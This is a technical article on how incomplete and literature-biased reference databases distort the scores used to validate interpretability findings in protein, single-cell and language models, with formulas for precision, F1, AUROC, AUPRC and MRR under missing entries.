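# Validating interpretability findings against incomplete and biased reference data

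## What is scored, and against what

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Researchers often test a finding by comparing it with a curated reference, such as a protein database, a list of the genes each regulator controls, or a mechanism described in earlier research. These references omit many true facts and cover much-studied subjects more fully than neglected ones. A score therefore depends on both the finding and the reference's coverage, and their effects are hard to separate.

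*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) describes an internal feature of a protein model, f/939, that activates on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short stretch of sequence that recurs across a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it activates strongly have a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, a hand-reviewed protein database. Scoring against Swiss-Prot would count the exception, B2GFH1, as an error. But the sequence around the activated residue closely resembles the labelled Nudix boxes, and InterPro, a second database, lists a Nudix motif in the same protein, though it doesn't settle the exact residue. The simplest explanation is that the activation was correct and Swiss-Prot was missing a label.

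### Models and claims

Protein language models, such as the ESM-2 family that Simon and Zou studied, take in a protein as a string of amino acids, or residues, and are trained to predict residues that have been hidden. Single-cell models take in the activity of thousands of genes in one cell. Geneformer receives the genes ranked by how strongly the cell expresses them, while scGPT receives the expression values themselves. Each was trained on at least 30 million cells to predict part of a cell's profile from the rest. Text language models, such as those behind chatbots, learn to predict the next word or word fragment. All of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers containing units called attention heads that move information between positions in the input. Each position holds a residue, a gene, or a word or word fragment.

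The most modest claim about such a model is that some property can be read from its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. To test this, a researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations, for example whether a residue sits in a helix, and checks the predictions against known structures.

A claim about a feature goes further and gives a meaning to one direction in the activations. The directions usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

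$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is active on this input. Training pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero for any one input. Simon and Zou turned the 320 dimensions of each ESM-2 layer into 10,240 features this way. The autoencoder supplies the directions without names. A researcher then adds a claim such as "f/939 detects Nudix boxes", and that claim needs checking.

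An edge claim states a directed relation between two items. In single-cell work it usually has the form "gene A regulates gene B". Researchers often score such an edge using attention heads, giving it a higher score the more strongly the model attends between the positions of A and B. An edge can also join two components of the model itself. A circuit is a set of such components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour, such as copying a word that appeared earlier in the text. Most circuit claims concern language models.

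### How an entry gets into a reference

Swiss-Prot is the reviewed part of UniProt's protein knowledgebase. Its curators write each record from published experiments and computational predictions. The release of 4 November 2026 contains 576,073 proteins and draws on 314,855 references (UniProt, 2026). In January, the whole knowledgebase had 203 million entries, according to the Japanese sequence databank DDBJ (2026). Less than 0.3% of them were in Swiss-Prot, and the rest were unreviewed.

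UniProt also grades the evidence that each protein exists. In Swiss-Prot, 21.2% of entries have evidence at the protein level, and 66.9% rest on homology, meaning resemblance to a known relative. These figures do not give the share of individual labels, such as "Nudix box", that rest on an experiment. The labels also change between releases. In one release, UniProt added only 332 sequences but revised the annotations of 506,048 entries. Most of those revisions are presumably small, but anyone who reports a score against Swiss-Prot ought to say which release they used.

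The Gene Ontology consists of a vocabulary and a body of annotations. The vocabulary has terms for what a gene product (usually a protein) does, where in the cell it does it, and which larger process it serves. Each annotation links one gene product to one term. At the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), curators read papers in full and assign the most specific term that the evidence proves. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Gene Ontology Consortium, 2025) reports 1,135,364 experimentally supported annotations from over 185,000 papers, excluding annotations that state only that one protein binds another.

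The full release of 19 June 2026 is more than ten times that size. Gene Ontology's *Important* (2026), a notice to users, gives 14,736,040 annotations for 1,750,636 gene products. The rest rely on indirect evidence, much of it electronic, meaning that a program assigns the term and no curator reviews the result. According to Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes*, users generally cannot trace such an annotation to an experiment. Electronic annotations make up more than 99% of EMBL-EBI's own, larger annotation database.

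Human genes are better annotated than most. The Gene Ontology Consortium found that 68% of the protein-coding ones have annotations based on experiments. A reviewed set of annotations, with functions inferred from evolutionary relatives, covered 82% in its first version and 84% in its second. But only 47% of the genes have an annotation for all three aspects (function, location and process) in the second version, so a gene can be in the reference while much of what it does is missing.

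TRRUST is far smaller. It lists the genes controlled by transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes up or down. For the first version, described in *TRRUST*, Han, Shim and colleagues (2015) text-mined the sentences of about 20 million Medline abstracts and then curated the candidate relations by hand. The curators therefore saw only the relations that text mining had found, though the evidence for those relations comes from experiments. The second version holds 8,444 human relations for 800 transcription factors, an average of between ten and eleven targets each. *New Insights into the Regulatory Role of Ferroptosis in Ankylosing Spondylitis*, which used the second version, traces that version's relations to 11,237 articles on small-scale studies. TRRUST was last updated in May 2017, according to the Database Commons catalogue page *TRRUST*. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic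 Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, points out that TRRUST and DoRothEA, another collection of relations between transcription factors and their targets, both contain only a fraction of the true interactions, and then uses TRRUST as a reference.

STRING has the broadest coverage, with 59.3 million proteins from 12,535 organisms by its own count. Its basic entry is a "functional association", which means that two proteins contribute to a common function, whether or not they touch. *The STRING database in 2025* (Szklarczyk, Nastou and colleagues, 2024) describes seven channels of evidence. Three infer associations from genomes alone, for instance from genes that are next to each other in many bacteria. The other four are co-expression (genes whose activity rises and falls together), laboratory experiments, curated databases,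 and text mining for proteins that papers mention together. STRING converts the evidence in each channel into a confidence score between 0 and 1, calibrated against the pathway maps in the KEGG database. It then transfers scores to related protein pairs in other species and combines the channels as if they were largely independent.

STRING imports relations from KEGG and from Reactome, another pathway database, so a model's agreement with all three does not count as three independent confirmations. STRING's co-expression channel now also draws on large single-cell collections, the same kind of data Geneformer and scGPT learn from, so a model could match that channel only because both summarise similar measurements. STRING's newest layer, a network of directed regulatory relations, takes many of its entries from a language model that extracts them from papers. On test sentences, the language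 model had a precision of 75.2% and a recall of 71.8%, so this layer contains wrong entries as well as gaps.

Perturbation data are measured directly in cells, so they can show a gene's response even if no curator has read about that gene. With CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), a laboratory silences one gene, measures the activity of the other genes, and compares the result with untreated cells. The dataset that Kendiukhov used covers 2,024 silenced genes in more than 640,000 cells of K562, a human leukaemia line. A response does not show that the silenced gene acts directly on the responding gene, because the effect may pass through several genes in between.

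### How a feature gets its label

For the features of a single-cell model, the usual route to a label is an enrichment test. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, took the 20 genes on which each feature was most active and compared them with the gene sets listed in Gene Ontology, KEGG, Reactome, STRING and TRRUST. If a set holds $K$ of the $N$ genes under consideration and shares $k$ genes with the feature's top $n$, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an overlap at least that large from a random draw:

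$$p = \sum_{i \ge k} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If a set contains 100 of 10,000 genes, 20 genes chosen at random will share 0.2 genes with it on average, and three or more with a probability of about 0.001. An overlap of three would be convincing in a single test, but the researcher tests many sets, and a thousand tests will produce about one such overlap by chance.

Kendiukhov therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 0.05 to hold the expected share of chance findings among the accepted labels to 5%. The correction sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $r$ at which the p-value is no more than $0.05\,r/m$, and accepts everything up to that rank. With 1,000 sets, the threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.00005. An overlap of three genes misses this threshold, and an overlap of four, with a p-value of about 0.00004,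 just meets it. The result also depends on the background. If the 20 genes had come from a pool of 2,000, one shared gene would be expected by chance, and four would no longer be enough.

At least one label was assigned to 52.4% of Geneformer's 82,525 features and 31.0% of scGPT's 24,527. A feature whose top genes include CDK1 and CDC20, for example, was labelled a cell-cycle feature. Many features have more than one label, and labelled Geneformer features average nearly eight each. Gene Ontology and Reactome supplied 299,359 of the 336,067 feature-label pairs, while TRRUST's target sets supplied only 2,222. The labelling rate therefore mostly measures how well features match known pathways and processes, and gives very little information about regulation. An unlabelled feature may be noise, or it may match something that no database lists.

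### Counting hits and errors

Once a claim and a reference are in the same form, scoring only requires counting. Suppose a method reports 40 of 1,000 possible edges, while the reference contains 50.

| | Recorded in the reference | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | 20 true positives | 20 false positives |
| Not claimed | 30 false negatives | 930 true negatives |

Precision is the share of claims that the reference confirms, here 20/40 or 0.50. Recall is the share of recorded edges that the method found, 20/50 or 0.40. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 / 0.90 \approx 0.44$, and is high only when precision and recall are both high. None of the three uses the 930 true negatives. Counting them would make a method that claimed nothing look accurate, since it would agree with the reference on 950 of the 1,000 edges.

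Many methods give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these methods, researchers often report AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the share of unrecorded candidates claimed as the threshold for a claim loosens. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen recorded candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen unrecorded one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

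The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In Kendiukhov's attention study, nine scGPT runs used growing numbers of kidney cells. AUROC against TRRUST rose from 0.86 to 0.93 between 200 and 3,000 cells, but F1 fell in all nine runs at the first increase in cell number and in seven of nine at the second. F1 here covers only the top-ranked edges, whereas AUROC averages over the whole ranking.

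The unit of counting matters as much. Simon and Zou scored their features against 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, many of which label a whole domain, a section of a protein that can be hundreds of residues long. Feature f/7653 activates on two fixed positions in the domain of one enzyme family, the tyrosine recombinases. It activated in all 45 of these proteins in the test set with no false positives, but its recall by residue was only 0.011, giving an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou counted recall by domain and precision by residue, which raises both recall and F1 to 1. This rule seems fairer for a narrow feature, but it also counts a whole domain as found after a single hit.

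All these measures are usually computed with closed-world scoring, which counts everything absent from the reference as false, including the claims in the "not recorded" column of the table. If some of the 20 unconfirmed edges exist in the cell, the reference has missing entries and those claims are apparent false positives, meaning they are true but scored as false. The activation of f/939 on B2GFH1 is very probably an apparent false positive too. The enrichment test follows the same convention, since it treats a gene outside a listed set as a non-member. How far missing entries shift each measure depends on how many there are and where they fall.

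### True of the world, or true of the model

A match with a reference database bears on whether gene A regulates gene B in cells, but authors often present it as support for the claim that the model uses a link from A to B. Even a complete reference would leave that claim about the model open.

*From conservation scores to language models*, a review of models for interpreting genetic variants, reports that in some protein models up to 63% of the strongest attention weights connect residues that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. The attention weights therefore carry information about structure. The review cautions that this match is only a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the model relies on that information for its predictions.

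One way to test whether the attention heads that match a reference database matter to the model is to switch them off. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their edges matched TRRUST, then switched off groups of them and measured how well the model's edges still predicted the results of gene silencing. Removing the 50 best-matching heads lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.701, which is within the noise, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically clear drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the best-matching, "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

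The result may instead reflect where Kendiukhov measured the score. The baseline of 0.704 is also the score of edges read from layer 13. If that was the layer used, switching off heads in later layers, where agreement with TRRUST is strongest, could not have changed the score. Removing every head in layer 14 left the score exactly at baseline, which fits this explanation. The best-matching heads also changed the model's output 23 times as much as random heads did, so the model evidently uses them for something. The experiment does show that agreement with TRRUST is a poor guide to which heads matter for this prediction.

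A finding can also be correct about the model but wrong about cells. The expression of two genes may rise together in dividing cells because a third gene drives both. A model that predicts one from the other will often be right, although neither regulates the other. A scorer with a perfect database would mark the edge between them as false, even though the model uses it.

Models can also lack real relations. In the autoencoder study, Kendiukhov tested whether the Geneformer features that responded when CRISPRi silenced a transcription factor were enriched for that factor's TRRUST targets. They were for only three of 48 factors. Kendiukhov interprets this as a limit of the model, which is plausible, but TRRUST may instead lack the targets that did respond, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. The small sample of 20 silenced cells per factor could also have contributed by making responses hard to detect.

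The first question mostly doesn't apply to circuits in language models. A claim that certain attention heads copy an earlier word is only about the model, so no laboratory measurement or curated database can confirm it. The usual reference is a published circuit, which other researchers found with their own interpretability methods.

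## How missing entries change the scores

Gaps are easiest to analyse when they are uniform. Suppose every entry in the reference is correct, and every true relation has the same probability $c$ of being included, whichever gene it involves and however a method scores it. Statisticians call such entries "selected completely at random". Kumar and Lambert (2024), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, warn that real data often break the equal-probability assumption, for instance because doctors are more likely to diagnose severe cases than mild ones. Literature bias breaks it too. Even uniform gaps cut some scores to a fraction of their true value while leaving others almost unchanged, and they can reverse the ranking of two methods.

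### Precision, recall and F1

Let $R$ be the number of true relations, and let a method make $n$ claims, of which $T$ are true. Its true precision is $T/n$ and its true recall is $T/R$. The reference holds about $cR$ of the true relations. Because the gaps have nothing to do with the method's choices, it also holds about $cT$ of the $T$ relations that the method found, and these are the only claims it can confirm. Therefore

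$$\text{observed precision} = \frac{cT}{n} = c \times \text{true precision}$$

$$\text{observed recall} = \frac{cT}{cR} = \frac{T}{R} = \text{true recall}$$

In this example, there are 1,000 true relations, and a method makes 625 claims, 500 of them correct. A labelled share of 0.20 changes the scores as follows.

| | Full reference | Reference with $c$ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,000 | 200 |
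| Confirmed claims, out of 625 | 500 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Closed-world scoring counts 525 errors here, but only 125 are real. The other 400 only appear to be false positives. Anyone who relied on the precision of 0.16 would probably discard a method that is right four times out of five.

Recall is correct only on average. Its standard error is about 0.03 with 200 entries and would be about 0.11 with 20, so recall measured against a very small reference is unreliable. It is also unbiased only if the recorded relations are representative of all true ones. Wang, Wen and Morrison (2024) do not expect lists of disease genes to meet this condition, in *Imperfect gold standard gene sets yield inaccurate evaluation of causal gene identification*.

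### Why AUROC hardly moves

AUROC compares a random recorded candidate with a random unrecorded one. Under uniform gaps, the recorded candidate is simply a random true relation. The unrecorded one is false with probability $1-a$, where $a$ is the class prior, and in that case the comparison comes out right with a probability equal to the true AUROC. With probability $a$ the unrecorded candidate is a true relation as well. The comparison is then between two random true relations, and each is equally likely to score higher. Adding the two cases gives

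$$\text{observed AUROC} = (1-a) \times \text{true AUROC} + \frac{a}{2}$$

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) derive the same relation in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* and solve it for the true value, which is useful if $a$ is known. With a true AUROC of 0.90 and $a$ = 0.02, the observed value is 0.892.

Missing entries can affect precision much more than AUROC, even when both are computed from the same reference. Suppose the 1,000 true relations above are spread among 40,200 candidates. The reference records 200, which leaves 40,000 unrecorded candidates, and 800 of those are true, so $a$ is 0.02. These 800 missing entries are only 2% of the pool that AUROC treats as false. But because the method favors true relations, missing entries make up 400 of its 625 claims, or 64%. Precision is computed only from the claims, so counting those 400 as false lowers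 it sharply. AUROC averages over the whole pool, where the missing entries are too few to have much effect.

The method labels 125 of the 39,200 false candidates as true, or 0.3%. Scored against the reference, it appears to mislabel 525 of 40,000, or 1.3%. This moves its point on the curve one percentage point to the right, on an axis that runs from 0 to 100.

Under uniform gaps, $a$ cannot exceed the share of true relations among all candidates, which is 2.5% in this example, so the expected AUROC would fall by no more than 0.01 even if the reference omitted nearly every true relation. The effect on AUROC is probably similarly small for the real references in this field. If each of roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes is a possible target of TRRUST's 800 transcription factors, there are 16 million candidate pairs. If TRRUST's 8,444 relations were a twentieth of the true ones, about 1% of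 the pairs would be true, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.896, and every measured precision would be a twentieth of its true value.

This stability has a price, because the property that protects AUROC from missing entries also makes it insensitive to the top of the list. Consider two rankings of the 40,200 candidates:

- The first ranking puts 800 of the true relations in the first 800 places and scatters the other 200 at random among the false candidates. Its AUROC is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$.
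- The second ranking opens with 3,920 false candidates, a tenth of all the false ones, and only then lists the 1,000 true relations. Its AUROC is also 0.90.

If a laboratory tested the first 800 candidates in each ranking, it would confirm all of them from the first ranking and none from the second. Both rankings nevertheless score 0.892 against the incomplete reference. Measured against the same reference, precision among the first 800 is 0.20 for the first ranking and 0 for the second. The 0.20 is five times too low, but precision still distinguishes the two rankings.

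### The area under the precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for a claim loosens, and the area under it (AUPRC) gives much more weight to the top of the list than AUROC does. Uniform gaps leave recall where it was at every threshold and multiply precision by $c$. The whole curve drops by that factor, and the area with it:

$$\text{observed AUPRC} \approx c \times \text{true AUPRC}$$

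Jain and colleagues ran an experiment that can be used to check both formulas. They took twelve public datasets with known labels, kept the labels of some positive examples, and mixed the remaining positives into an unlabelled pool, which they scored as negative. In the Shuttle dataset, 1,000 positives kept their labels, and the pool of 10,000 contained about 1,390 more. That makes $a$ 0.139 and $c$ about 0.42. AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.929, and AUPRC fell from 0.992 to 0.414. The formulas give 0.93 and 0.415.

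AUPRC errors were much larger than AUROC errors across all twelve datasets, and Jain and colleagues conclude that an uncorrected AUPRC is not particularly meaningful. Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019) similarly warn in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning* that accuracy estimates from such biomedical data can be "wildly inaccurate", depending on the fraction of positive examples.

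The verdict on AUPRC seems right for a score taken alone, or for scores from two references with different labelled shares, but too harsh for comparing methods on a single reference. Uniform gaps multiply every method's area by the same $c$, so they preserve the order of the methods. They also preserve each method's ratio to chance. A random ranking has a precision equal to the share of candidates that count as true, which in the example is 0.025 on the full reference and 0.005 on the incomplete one. The method's area and the random area both shrink fivefold, so a method that scores ten times better than chance on the full reference also does so on the incomplete one.

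### How F1 can reverse a ranking

Precision, recall, AUROC and AUPRC all keep two methods in the right order under uniform gaps, apart from sampling noise. F1 doesn't, because it combines a quantity that shrinks with one that stays the same. With true precision $P$ and true recall $r$,

$$\text{observed F1} = \frac{2cPr}{cP + r}$$

Suppose method 1 makes few claims and is usually right, while method 2 finds three times as many true relations with more errors.

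| | Precision | Recall | F1, full reference | F1, $c$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.052 |
| Method 2 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.034 |

Method 2 scores clearly higher than the other method on the full reference and clearly lower on the incomplete one. When $c$ is small, $cP$ is much smaller than $r$, so the denominator is close to $r$ and the formula reduces to about $2cP$. This no longer includes recall, so F1 ranks methods almost entirely by precision. For these two methods, the order flips once $c$ falls below 0.36, so a reference that misses about two thirds of the true relations is enough to reverse it.

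With 1,000 true relations, method 2 makes about 1,714 claims, and the reference with $c$ = 0.05 contains 30 of them. F1 counts the other 1,684 as false positives, although 570 of them are true. A method can therefore raise its F1 against a sparse reference just by making fewer claims.

The shift can be described more exactly with $F_\beta$, a weighted version of F1 that treats recall as $\beta$ times as important as precision. The observed F1 is a constant multiple of the true $F_\beta$ with $\beta = \sqrt{c}$. At $c$ = 0.05, $\beta$ is about 0.22, so a researcher who reports F1 against such a reference unintentionally ranks the methods by a measure that treats recall as less than a quarter as important as precision.

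### Evidence from knowledge graphs

Knowledge graph researchers have studied the same problem with a reference they could make complete. A knowledge graph stores facts as pairs of items joined by a relation, such as "Rosemère is located in Quebec". A completion model learns from part of the graph and ranks candidate answers to queries such as "what is located in Quebec?". The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1/rank over the known answers. Before ranking one known answer, the scorer removes the other known answers from the list, but true answers missing from the graph stay in the list and push it down.

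*Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (Yang, Lin and Zhang, 2022) gives an example from a widely used graph, a query for sports that were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics. The test set contains two answers, swimming and sailing, and the model ranked both fifth, for an MRR of 0.20. The four sports ranked above them (water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping) were also part of those Games. When Yang and colleagues checked the top 30 predictions by hand and added the missing answers, the MRR rose to 0.82. AUROC would have barely changed, because a shift of four places is negligible among the graph's 14,505 items.

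*Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) describes a model that ranked Rosemère 146th for a query about Quebec. Removing 137 recorded answers from the ranking moved Rosemère up to 9th, and also removing the true answers missing from the graph moved it to 2nd. The standard procedure removes only the recorded answers, so it gives a reciprocal rank of 0.11 instead of 0.50.

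These examples could be unlucky queries, so Yang and colleagues also worked out the expected effect. In their simplified model, a system sorts candidates into likely and unlikely answers and orders each group at random. Let $\ell$ be the probability that a true answer lands in the likely group, and $N$ the number of true answers to the query. If the reference holds a share $c$ of them, then approximately

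$$\text{MRR} \approx \frac{\ln\big(\ell\,(1-c)(N+2)\big) + 0.577}{(1-c)(N+1)}$$

Because of the logarithm, the score rises slowly as the system improves. With 43 true answers and $c$ = 0.65, a system that recognises half of them gets an MRR of 0.17, one that recognises 70% gets 0.19, and a perfect one gets 0.22. A better system places more of the recorded answers near the top, but it also places more of the missing answers above them, which cancels most of the gain.

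Noise can easily hide differences this small. For the same $N$ and $c$ and a system with $\ell$ = 0.70, Yang and colleagues calculate that keeping the chance of a wrong ordering at 5% takes 1,140 queries when two systems differ by 0.05 in $\ell$, and 28,500 when they differ by 0.01. These numbers look too low. Their formula gives about 1,900 and 47,000 with the values they state, and the published figures fit a 10% chance of error instead. However, the formula treats the two systems' results as independent, and a paired comparison on the same queries could need fewer.

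To test the theory on trained models, Yang and colleagues generated an artificial graph of family trees with 6,004 people and 192,532 facts. A reasoning program deduced every relation, such as "sister of" and "nephew of", from the parent–child links, so the graph was complete until the researchers removed facts at random. They trained 18 models of four types and scored them on 500 queries, once against the complete graph and once against the thinned one. As predicted, the score on the thinned graph flattened as the score on the complete graph rose, and it flattened more when more facts were missing. Some models also ranked in the wrong order on the thinned graph. When a quarter of all facts were removed, which left 47% of the facts that the models had not trained on, several versions of one model scored above a version of another on the complete graph but below it on the thinned one.

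In another test, Yang and colleagues used one model's predictions to decide which facts to remove. This moved the other models' curves further apart, so a given score on the thinned graph was even less informative about the score on the complete one. Adding queries cannot fix this, because the gaps now shift the expected score itself. Literature bias causes the same kind of problem, because the gaps depend on how well studied a gene is.

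Yang and colleagues suggest reporting a second measure that falls more slowly with rank, such as $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, and trusting a comparison more if both measures agree. Moon and colleagues use $1/\text{rank}^{\alpha}$ with an adjustable exponent, after rescaling. At an exponent of 0.25, Rosemère's 9th and 2nd places score 0.58 and 0.84 before that rescaling, a much smaller gap than between the 0.11 and 0.50 they score under $1/\text{rank}$. As with AUROC, a measure that is less sensitive to missing answers at the top is also less sensitive to real errors there.

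### What a measure can detect

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures for scoring explanations of single units, such as neurons or SAE features, by deliberately corrupting the concept labels on the inputs. The missing-labels test deleted a random half of a concept's labels, and the extra-labels test added labels to random inputs until the concept had twice as many. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in both tests. They ran the tests on units from vision and language models in eight settings, and also on simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

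Only five measures passed: F1, intersection over union (which always ranks methods in the same order as F1), correlation, cosine similarity and one form of AUPRC. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activation as the truth and the label as the prediction, which swaps the names of precision and recall and changes which version of AUROC and AUPRC is the standard one. With the reference as the truth, the results for a simulated perfect unit that is active on one input in a thousand are:

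| Measure | Change when half the labels are missing | Change when half the labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | −0.50 | 0 |
| Recall | 0 | −0.50 |
| F1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| AUROC | −0.0003 | −0.25 |
| AUPRC | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The first column agrees with the formulas for uniform gaps at $c$ = 0.5. AUROC changes little because the concept is rare. For a unit that is active on half of all inputs, the same deletion lowers AUROC by 0.17, as the formula predicts.

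Oikarinen and colleagues designed the missing-labels test to catch explanations that are too narrow, so they count a fall in the score as a success. When the reference data is incomplete, the same fall is a problem. In their example, a neuron responds to pets, and the six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "dog" covers two of the three images that activate the neuron, so its precision is 0.67, and a good measure should rate it below "pet". But the counts would be identical if the explanation were "pet" and an annotator had forgotten to tag the cat, and the lower score would then be an artefact of the missing tag.

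No measure computed from these counts can tell the two cases apart. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for evaluations that use generated images as positive examples and count ordinary images as negatives even if they show the concept. In that setting, they consider a measure that is unaffected by missing labels, such as AUROC, desirable, but they advise against relying on it alone because it would also fail to detect an explanation that is too narrow. Evaluators therefore risk either penalizing a correct explanation because labels are missing or accepting one that is too narrow, depending on the measure they choose. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the reference, such as the InterPro entry that supported f/939's activation on B2GFH1.

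### Bounds that need no assumption about the gaps

If the gaps may fall anywhere but every entry is correct, true precision lies between the observed value and 1, because confirmed claims are all true and unconfirmed ones may be true or false. In the first example, that range is 0.16 to 1. Wang and colleagues make the same point about lists of disease genes, and Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, describe their scores against sparse Swiss-Prot labels as lower bounds for this reason.

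The interval is wide, and only outside knowledge can narrow it. If we knew that the reference lacked at most 100 relations, then at most 200 of the 625 claims could be true, and the upper end would drop to 0.32. Without such knowledge, the upper end is 1 for every method, so the intervals of any two methods overlap. The bound shows that a method is at least as precise as its score, but not which of two methods is more precise.

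Recall is even less certain. In the same example, it could be close to 0 if a great many true relations are missing from both the reference and the method's output, or as high as 0.86 if all 525 unconfirmed claims are true and nothing else is missing from the reference.

If the reference contains wrong entries, a confirmed claim may be false, so the lower end is no longer guaranteed. If a share $w$ of the confirmed claims rests on wrong entries, the lower end becomes the observed precision times $1-w$. About one in four of the relations that STRING's language model extracts are wrong. If confirmed claims were wrong at that rate, the lower end would fall from 0.16 to 0.12. The error rate among confirmed claims may differ from the rate in the whole reference, and it will be higher if the method repeats the reference's mistakes, for example because both drew on the same papers.

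Wrong entries that fall at random have a different effect. Add 20 of them to the 200 correct entries in the example. The method claims only 125 of the 39,200 false candidates, so it will almost certainly hit none of the 20, and precision stays at 0.16. Recall falls from 0.50 to 0.45, because the reference now contains 20 relations that the method rightly leaves out. For AUROC, Jain and colleagues give a general formula. If $b$ is the share of entries that are correct, it amounts to

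$$\text{observed AUROC} = 0.5 + (b-a)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

The 800 missing entries lowered AUROC from 0.900 to 0.892. The 20 wrong entries lowered it further, to 0.856, a drop more than four times as large from one-fortieth as many entries. This affects how strict a reference should be. Wang and colleagues expect gene sets with more certain entries to leave out more of the true genes. When true relations are rare and the gaps are uniform, having fewer wrong entries and more missing ones raises AUROC, but observed precision falls with every true relation that the stricter rule leaves out.

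## How literature bias enters the scores

Real references are much more likely to include a relation involving a well-studied gene than an equally real one involving an obscure gene. A method can therefore score well by learning only which genes are well studied, and a worse method can outscore a better one. If references omitted relations uniformly, precision would still rank the two methods correctly.

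### From attention to entries

Biologists have concentrated on the same minority of human genes for decades. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, counted the publications on each gene and found that the 16% of genes reported by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature of 2015. Publication counts for 2011–2015 had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those for earlier years (1 would mean an identical order). Some of the causes are practical. Fifteen properties, such as a gene's length and how much RNA cells make from it, predicted the number of publications with a rank correlation of about 0.6. A model that also included the amount of research on related genes in other organisms reached 0.87. An early start also helps. The first-numbered member of a gene family, such as AKT1, tends to have more publications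 than the second, AKT2, although the two are close relatives.

Proteins that attract more attention are tested more often. To find out which proteins bind each other, a laboratory often picks one as "bait" and looks for others that stick to it. In *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024) combined 41,862 studies of this and related kinds. The number of times a protein had served as bait correlated at 0.57 with its number of recorded partners. *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements* had already reported a correlation above 0.5, higher than the correlation between a protein's abundance and its number of partners (0.21 to 0.46).

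The correlation could also arise because laboratories prefer baits that really do have many partners. But Blumenthal and colleagues showed that repeated testing alone can produce highly connected proteins, or hubs. They simulated 16,777 proteins, none of which interact with each other, and gave each test of a pair a 1 in 1,700 chance of a false positive. A bait tested once against all the others gains about ten false partners, and a bait tested 100 times gains about 960. When they used the real number of times each protein had been tested as bait, the simulated network had a few hubs and many sparsely connected proteins, much like the real network.

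Study bias makes the identity of the real network's hubs doubtful, though it doesn't prove them false. In the uncorrected network, the top 50 hubs were enriched for many diseases, especially cancers. Blumenthal and colleagues corrected for study bias in three ways, and each removed the cancer enrichment. Two left no disease enrichment. The third left some for diseases of the nervous system, probably because its hubs included many chaperones, which help other proteins fold and so plausibly do have many partners.

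For transcription factors, the best measurement of the bias comes from Chu, Morin and colleagues (2021), in *Experiment level curation of transcriptional regulatory interactions in neurodevelopment*. They collected candidate papers from seven curated resources, the largest of which was TRRUST, and from their own PubMed search. In the existing resources, 316 factors accounted for 90% of the papers. No source had a candidate paper for 749 factors (34% of the total). The number of candidate papers for a factor had a rank correlation of 0.86 with its total number of papers in PubMed. TBR1, a factor implicated in autism and intellectual disability, had eight candidate papers.

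The choice of targets looks biased as well. The 1,499 relations that Chu and colleagues curated contain more than 77,000 routes from one gene to another, compared with an average of 55,411 in random networks that allow for the uneven coverage of factors. They attribute the difference to researchers' tendency to test relations between genes they already suspect of being connected. They also found only 11 experiments with a negative result in 1,310 papers. A missing entry in such a database therefore almost never means that somebody tested the relation and ruled it out, but closed-world scoring treats it as if somebody had.

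CollecTRI, a larger successor to TRRUST, has the same weakness. *Expanding the coverage of regulons from high-confidence prior knowledge* (Müller-Dott, Tsirvouli and colleagues, 2023) reports 43,175 relations for 1,186 factors, or about 36 per factor, compared with TRRUST's ten or eleven. CollecTRI's labelled share should therefore be higher. But there is little reason to expect more even coverage, because every relation needs a supporting publication and the sources include TRRUST and three other databases from Chu and colleagues' survey.

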